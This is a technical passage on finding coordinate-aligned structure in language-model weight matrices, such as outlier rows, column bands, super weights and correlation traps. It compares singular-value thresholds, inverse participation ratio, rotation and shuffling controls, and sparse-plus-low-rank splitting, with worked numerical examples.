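Inspecting individual entries can also fail to reveal coordinate structure. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, compared the inputs and outputs of query matrices in several Llama models. They looked for output channels with a consistently large value, defined as a mean more than four standard deviations above the overall average and little variation between tokens. Some of these channels appeared only after multiplication by the query matrix. About 1% of the matrix's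 rows were responsible, yet these rows looked ordinary in the mean and standard deviation of their weights.

To see whether these rows matter, Raman and colleagues replaced all the weights in each with the row's mean. They compared the resulting perplexity on WikiText with the effect of doing the same to a random 1% of rows:

| Model | Unchanged | Triggering rows replaced | Random rows replaced |
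|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 5.57 | 38.92 | 7.51 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.94 | 480.81 | 7.17 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.36 | 774.73 | 4.45 |

Key matrices behaved similarly, but value matrices did not. Raman and colleagues selected the rows for their large outputs, so we would expect removing them to do more damage than removing random rows. But the difference is large enough to show that a row's mean and standard deviation are a poor guide to its importance.

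A second test, on LLaMA-3.2-3B, supports this. Replacing the channels of the query, key and value matrices that lay more than two standard deviations from the average raised perplexity from 7.83 to 10.97. Replacing the same number of random channels raised it to 14.04, so the unusual channels were less important than random ones. The normalization gains showed the opposite pattern, with perplexity rising to 61.95 when the unusual gains were replaced and only to 8.04 when random gains were replaced.

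A row can look ordinary and still produce a large constant output, because the output depends on how its weights line up with the input. If μ is the average input, row *w* has an average output of *w*·μ. Suppose *d* = 4,096, the row has length 1.28 and μ has length 30. A row in a random direction has an average output of about 0.6 in magnitude, while a row whose cosine with μ is 0.5 averages 19. Shuffling the second row's weights would reduce its average output to about the level of the first, without changing the row's mean or standard deviation.

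In this case, a direction shared by some rows might be detectable in the spectrum but not in the row statistics. If 41 of 4,096 rows line up with μ, their shared component is a rank-one term. By the threshold formula, this term produces an outlier singular value once each row's cosine with μ exceeds about 0.16. The singular values would still not show which rows were involved.

The rows of a query matrix belong to attention heads, so this result is not direct evidence of a privileged basis in the residual stream. But the same problem could arise for residual coordinates, because a column of ordinary length can have a large effect if its coordinate has a large activation.

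### Trained weights are not independent noise

The threshold of 64*s* assumes that everything except the rank-one term is independent noise, which is not true of a trained matrix. A Gaussian histogram does not show that the weights are independent. In the Pythia models that Ding examined, the histogram of the MLP weights stayed nearly Gaussian even though training had moved the weights far from their initial values. The weights can therefore become strongly related to one another while their histogram barely changes.

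The bulk can also contain something the model uses. In LLaMA-1-7B, Dewage and colleagues set 139,423 randomly chosen singular values below their threshold to zero. HellaSwag accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, but MMLU accuracy fell by 6 to 13 points in such tests. Their threshold was too low, so these singular values lay well inside the bulk. These drops do not prove that training put structure there, because later layers may have adapted to the random part of the weights.

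Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's theorem generalizes the formula for independent entries by making the threshold depend on the singular values of the background matrix. If the background's singular vectors have no special relation to the added term, the threshold in the square case is 1/*g*, with *g* evaluated at the edge of the bulk, and one can estimate it from the measured singular values.

The threshold can depend heavily on the shape of the background. If the background is a random orthogonal matrix with the same total energy as the noise, all its singular values are 64*s*. The function *g* then grows without limit near the edge, so there is no threshold. An entry of 30*s* produces a singular value of about 81*s*, clearly separate from the rest.

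Uneven noise has the opposite effect. Suppose half the columns are empty and the other half have twice the usual variance, which leaves the total energy unchanged. The edge of the bulk moves from 128*s* to about 155*s*. A single entry must now exceed 76*s* to separate from the bulk if it is in a filled column, and 118*s* if it is in an empty one, even though a tiny entry in an empty column would be obvious in the weights themselves. When the noise has preferred coordinates, the threshold depends on where the added term lies.

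Heavy-tailed entries can produce outlier singular values by themselves. If the probability of an entry larger than *x* falls like $x^{-a}$, the largest of *d*² entries grows like $d^{2/a}$, while the size a single entry needs to produce an outlier grows like $d^{1/2}$. For *a* below 4, the largest entries exceed that size once *d* is large enough. With lighter tails, the spectrum of a large matrix behaves much as it does with Gaussian noise.

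A lighter-tailed but non-Gaussian distribution can still make a signal easier to find. Perry and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, applying the right function to every entry before computing the eigenvalues reveals spikes that are not visible in the original eigenvalues. The function acts on the stored entries, so the result depends on the axes. This method is better suited to spread-out patterns than to super weights, because for heavy-tailed noise the function shrinks the largest entries.

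In *Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference*, Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2025) studied symmetric matrices with only a few nonzero noise entries in each row. When these entries have a nonzero average, the noise alone can produce a large eigenvalue separate from the bulk. As the signal grows stronger, its own eigenvalue may leave the bulk while the noise's eigenvalue is still the largest. The top eigenvector then does not line up with the signal at all, but the second one can.

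## Measurements that bring the coordinates back

The SVD also returns singular vectors, which in principle reveal any special coordinate, but they need a baseline and some of them are poorly defined. Other tests rotate or shuffle the matrix and check what changes.

### How localized a singular vector is

The usual measure of localization is the inverse participation ratio (IPR). For a vector *v* of length 1,

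$$\mathrm{IPR}(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} v_j^4$$

The IPR is 1 if *v* lies along one axis and 1/*k* if *v* is spread equally over *k* coordinates. If *v* points in a random direction, its entries are roughly Gaussian with variance 1/*d*, so the fourth power of each entry averages about 3/*d*² and the IPR averages about 3/*d*. The exact average is 3/(*d* + 2), which is also the value that *From pink to brown* (2026), a physics paper, uses for random quantum states. For *d* = 4,096 this is 0.00073, and the IPR typically varies by only about 0.00002 between random directions. Multiplying the IPR by *d* gives the kurtosis of the vector's entries if their mean is close to zero, so this is essentially the kurtosis test for activations applied to a singular vector.

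Only the singular vectors on the residual side of a matrix give information about the residual coordinates. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) computes the inverse participation ratio (IPR) for matrices of attention scores, whose singular vectors have one entry per token position, so its results do not apply to the residual coordinates.

*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the vectors of outlier singular values tend to be more localized than those of the bulk, but this depends on what caused the outlier. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes a symmetric matrix with one unusually large diagonal entry, where the outlier's eigenvector concentrates on that entry's coordinate. A rank-one term in a random direction can produce the same outlier eigenvalue, but with an eigenvector spread across many coordinates and an inverse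 participation ratio (IPR) of about 3/*d*.

Another approach is to compare the whole distribution of a singular vector's entries with a Gaussian. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) does this for image classifiers with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, only the singular vectors with the largest singular values had entries whose distribution deviated from a Gaussian.

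This test can easily miss a single special coordinate. If one coordinate holds a share *p* of the squared length, the other entries shrink by a factor of √(1 − *p*), and the test responds mainly to this shrinkage. To be detected at the 5% significance level, the coordinate must hold about 40% of the squared length when *d* = 512 and about 16% when *d* = 4,096. At the larger width, the test would usually miss a coordinate with 5% of the squared length, although such a coordinate raises the IPR to more than four times its random value. Thamm and colleagues also averaged the p-values over 15 neighboring singular values, which would make a single localized vector even harder to detect.

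A vector can also fail the Gaussian test without being localized. A vector whose entries are all ±1/√*d* is as spread out as possible, but its entries are far from Gaussian. Its IPR is 1/*d*, below the value for a random direction.

### Singular values that nearly coincide

Singular vectors are not unique when singular values repeat, so their IPR is not unique either. If two columns have the same length and are perpendicular to each other and to all the other columns, the SVD may return their two coordinate axes as input directions, each with an IPR of 1. It may also return (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 in those coordinates, each with an IPR of ½.

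When singular values are close but not equal, the singular vectors are unique but unstable. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of random weights with standard deviation *s* has 4,096 singular values between 0 and 128*s*, so neighboring values are *s*/32 apart on average. A random change of about 3% of *s* in every weight is enough to mix the vectors of neighboring singular values. The IPR of one vector inside the bulk therefore means little.

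The remedy is to treat the vectors as a group. For a group *G* of *k* neighboring singular values, compute how much of each axis lies in the space that their vectors span:

$$p_j = \sum_{i \in G} (v_i)_j^2$$

This number ranges from 0 to 1 and does not depend on which vectors the SVD routine picked within the group. For a random *k*-dimensional space it averages *k*/*d*. If 100 perpendicular columns of equal length form a group in a matrix of width 4,096, the SVD might return 100 vectors that each mix all 100 coordinates, with an IPR of about 0.03. But *p*_j is still 1 for each of these coordinates and 0 for the rest. In a random group of the same size, it would be 0.024 ± 0.003. The analyst should choose the groups from gaps in the spectrum before looking at the coordinates, because a search over many groupings will find some high values by chance.

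If all the singular values are equal, as they are for the identity matrix, the group includes all the vectors. The projection *p*_j is then 1 for every axis, so it can't distinguish one axis from another.

The same squared entries also determine the column lengths:

$$\|w_j\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i)_j^2$$

The more a column's axis lies along directions with large singular values, the longer the column is. One can therefore find bands from column lengths, without an SVD.

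### The random-rotation control

Random rotations provide a baseline for any statistic. The analyst draws a random orthogonal matrix *P*, replaces the folded reading matrix *W* with *WP*, and recomputes the statistic. The singular values must stay the same, which also serves as a check on the code. The input directions change from $v_i$ to $P^\top v_i$, so there is no need to repeat the SVD. If the original value falls outside the range of values from many such rotations, the statistic has detected some alignment with the stored axes.

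Elhage and colleagues applied this control to activations, and the kurtosis fell to about 3. It works equally well for column lengths and for the largest entry or IPR of a singular vector. The two sides of a matrix need separate controls, because rotating the residual side tests the residual coordinates, while rotating the other side tests the neuron or head coordinates.

Alignment with the axes can come from initialization as well as training. Many programs draw the initial weights from a uniform distribution, which has a kurtosis of 1.8. Rotating such a matrix raises the kurtosis of its entries to 3, so the control correctly detects a dependence on the axes even in an untrained model. If the initial weights are available, comparing them with the trained ones shows whether the alignment came from training.

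Staats and colleagues measured the overlap between singular vectors and activations, but that measurement cannot replace this control because the overlap is the same in a rotated copy of the model.

### Shuffling the entries

WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that analyzes a model's weights without any data, uses a different test: it randomly permutes all the entries of a weight matrix, recomputes the singular values and compares them with the Marchenko–Pastur law. Martin (2026) points out in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* that shuffling keeps the same weights and destroys only their arrangement. An outlier singular value that disappears after shuffling must have depended on the arrangement, while one that survives comes from the weights' overall distribution.

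Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, call the surviving outliers correlation traps. They attribute them to a few very large weights, to rank-one perturbations or to an unusually large mean, and add that they do not fully understand their origin. The list can be shortened. Shuffling scatters the entries of a rank-one term and turns it into noise, unless the term has a nonzero average or some very large entries. That leaves two causes:

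- A nonzero mean μ adds a rank-one term with singular value 4,096μ to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. This produces an outlier once μ exceeds *s*/64, even though no single weight looks unusual. Subtracting the mean removes it.
- A very large weight produces the same outlier wherever it lands, and many moderately large weights can produce outliers together.

### What the grokking experiments found

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but performs well on new ones only much later. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this decline anti-grokking. The shuffled weights showed no traps before the decline. At the end, the first layer averaged 7.5 traps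 and the second averaged one. With weight decay, which keeps weights small, the averages were 2 and 1, and test accuracy fell much less.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, repeated the experiment with a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition. An accuracy of 50% on ten digits is well above the 10% expected by chance, although the paper's abstract describes a fall "back to chance" in both models. For the transformer, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* reports that average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%, while the number of traps rose from zero to between 3 and 7 in each of its eight matrices. Traps also appeared late in the training of an eight-layer GPT-2-style model that had to combine pairs of invented facts.

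The same paper tested possible causes of the traps in the digit network:

| Change before shuffling | Average number of traps |
|---|---|
| None | 38.2 |
| Subtract each layer's mean | 36.4 |
| Shrink the largest weights, one per trap | 37.6 |
| Set the same weights to zero | 22.8 |

A shifted mean therefore explains few of the traps. The edits changed only as many weights as there were traps, so the next-largest weights could have produced the remaining outliers. The paper instead concludes from the last two rows that traps are more complex than a few large weights, but another of its controls supports the simpler explanation. Drawing every weight independently from the layer's own distribution gave 33.8 traps on average, compared with 34.0 for shuffling. The trap count thus depends almost entirely on the distribution of the weights, and mostly on its tails.

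Traps can still be useful for detecting overfitting. In the digit network, continued training raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 64.5% with the traps removed, to 58.9% with the largest weights shrunk, and to 50.8% without any intervention. Not every trap was harmful, since removing some made predictions worse.

These results apply only partly to large language models. The method found numerous traps in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but no one has tested how they affect generalization. A trap in these models could be a super weight that the model needs, like the one whose removal ruined Llama-7B. Trap counts also depend on the size of the matrix. To produce an outlier, a single weight must exceed about 20 standard deviations in the digit network's first layer, but 64 in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The same distribution of weights would therefore produce fewer traps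 in the larger matrix, unless the distribution had very heavy tails.

### One example through every test

Take a 4,096 × 4,096 reading matrix of Gaussian noise with standard deviation *s*, and add a rank-one term of strength 128*s* in one of three ways:

- **Single entry:** one weight increases by 128*s*.
- **Band:** one column receives a random vector of length 128*s*, which makes it 2.24 times as long as a typical column.
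- **Spread-out term:** the input and output directions are both random, so a typical weight changes by only about 0.03*s*.

In all three cases the largest singular value is about 160*s*, well above the edge of the bulk at 128*s*. The top input and output directions each have 75% of their squared length along the matching direction of the added term. For the single entry, this gives both directions an IPR of 0.75² ≈ 0.56.

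| Measurement | Single entry | Band | Spread-out term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 160*s* | 160*s* | 160*s* |
| Largest entry | 128*s* | about 8.5*s* | about 5.5*s* |
| Kurtosis of the entries | 19 | 3.01 | 3.00 |
| Longest column, relative to a typical one | 2.24 | 2.24 | 1.04 |
| Longest row, relative to a typical one | 2.24 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| IPR of the top input direction | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.0007 |
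| IPR of the top output direction | 0.56 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| IPR of the top input direction after rotating the residual side | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| Largest singular value after shuffling all entries | 160*s* | 128*s* | 128*s* |
| Largest singular value after shuffling within each column | 160*s* | 160*s* | 128*s* |

Shuffling all the entries identifies the single large weight but gives the same result for the band and the spread-out term. An analyst who relied on it alone would attribute both to learned correlations between many weights, although the band lies on a single residual coordinate. Shuffling only within each column preserves the column lengths, so the band keeps its outlier while the spread-out term becomes indistinguishable from noise.

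Rotating the residual side also distinguishes the cases. The single entry becomes a long row, because the large weight spreads over all the columns but stays in its row. The band becomes a spread-out term, and the spread-out term stays spread out.

Removing a trap resembles shrinking a large weight. Prakash and Martin remove a trap by deleting its singular direction from the shuffled matrix and then moving the entries back to their original places. In the single-entry example, the deleted piece has the value 160*s* × 0.75 = 120*s* at the large weight, so the weight shrinks from 128*s* to about 8*s*.

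### Splitting a matrix into sparse and low-rank parts

Instead of testing for each kind of structure separately, one can try to split a matrix into a low-rank part *L* and a sparse part *S* with few nonzero entries. The standard method, often called robust principal component analysis, solves

$$\min_{L,\,S}\ \|L\|_* + \lambda\|S\|_1 \qquad \text{subject to } L + S = W$$

Here ‖*L*‖_* is the sum of the singular values of *L*, and ‖*S*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of *S*. The first penalty favors few singular directions and the second favors few nonzero entries. For a *d* × *d* matrix, the usual choice of λ is 1/√*d*, or 1/64 in the example. Real weight matrices also need a third part for the noise, but the costs of the three added terms, taken alone, show how the method works. If each has strength θ, the costs are:

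| Added term | Cost in the sparse part | Cost in the low-rank part |
|---|---|---|
| Single entry | 0.016θ | θ |
| Band | 0.80θ | θ |
| Spread-out term | 41θ | θ |

The method clearly assigns the single entry to *S* and the spread-out term to *L*. The penalty for the band is nearly the same in either part, because the band fills only one column in 4,096 and has rank one. With the usual λ, the method puts the band in *S*, but increasing λ by 30% moves it to *L*. If all the band's entries have the same magnitude, the two penalties are exactly equal, and any split, such as 40% of the band in *L* and 60% in *S*, has the same total penalty, θ.

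A matrix splits uniquely into a low-rank part and a sparse part only if the low-rank part is spread over many coordinates and the nonzero entries of the sparse part are scattered over many rows and columns. A band breaks both conditions. Counting it as low-rank or sparse makes little difference for compression, but the label is not a discovery about the model. A better approach is to give bands their own part, with a penalty on the sum of the column lengths, or to set the long columns aside before splitting the rest.

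### Checks across matrices

Only a comparison with other matrices can show that a band belongs to the residual stream. Dewage and colleagues required a persistent band to appear in at least three layers. Whether that is enough depends on how many bands each layer has. If each of 32 layers had 30 bands placed at random among 4,096 coordinates, about seven coordinates would have bands in at least three layers.

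A simple control is to shuffle the coordinate labels separately in each layer and count again. This preserves every singular value and column length, so any excess over the shuffled count must come from coordinates that the layers share. Coordinate 2533 appears as a band in all 32 query matrices of LLaMA-2-7B, so its count would be well above the shuffled counts.

A long column may only make up for a small gain, so the useful quantity for coordinate *j* is |γ_j|‖w_j‖, the column length after folding.

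Comparing matrices can sometimes rule out the gain as the explanation, even when the gain is unknown. The query, key and value matrices of a layer in LLaMA-2-7B all take the same normalized vector as input, so folding multiplies column *j* of each by the same γ_j. If the long query columns at coordinate 2533 only made up for a small gain, the value columns should be long there too. But that coordinate appeared as a band in only one value matrix. This suggests that the query matrices weight coordinate 2533 more heavily, relative to other coordinates, than the value matrices do, whatever its gain.
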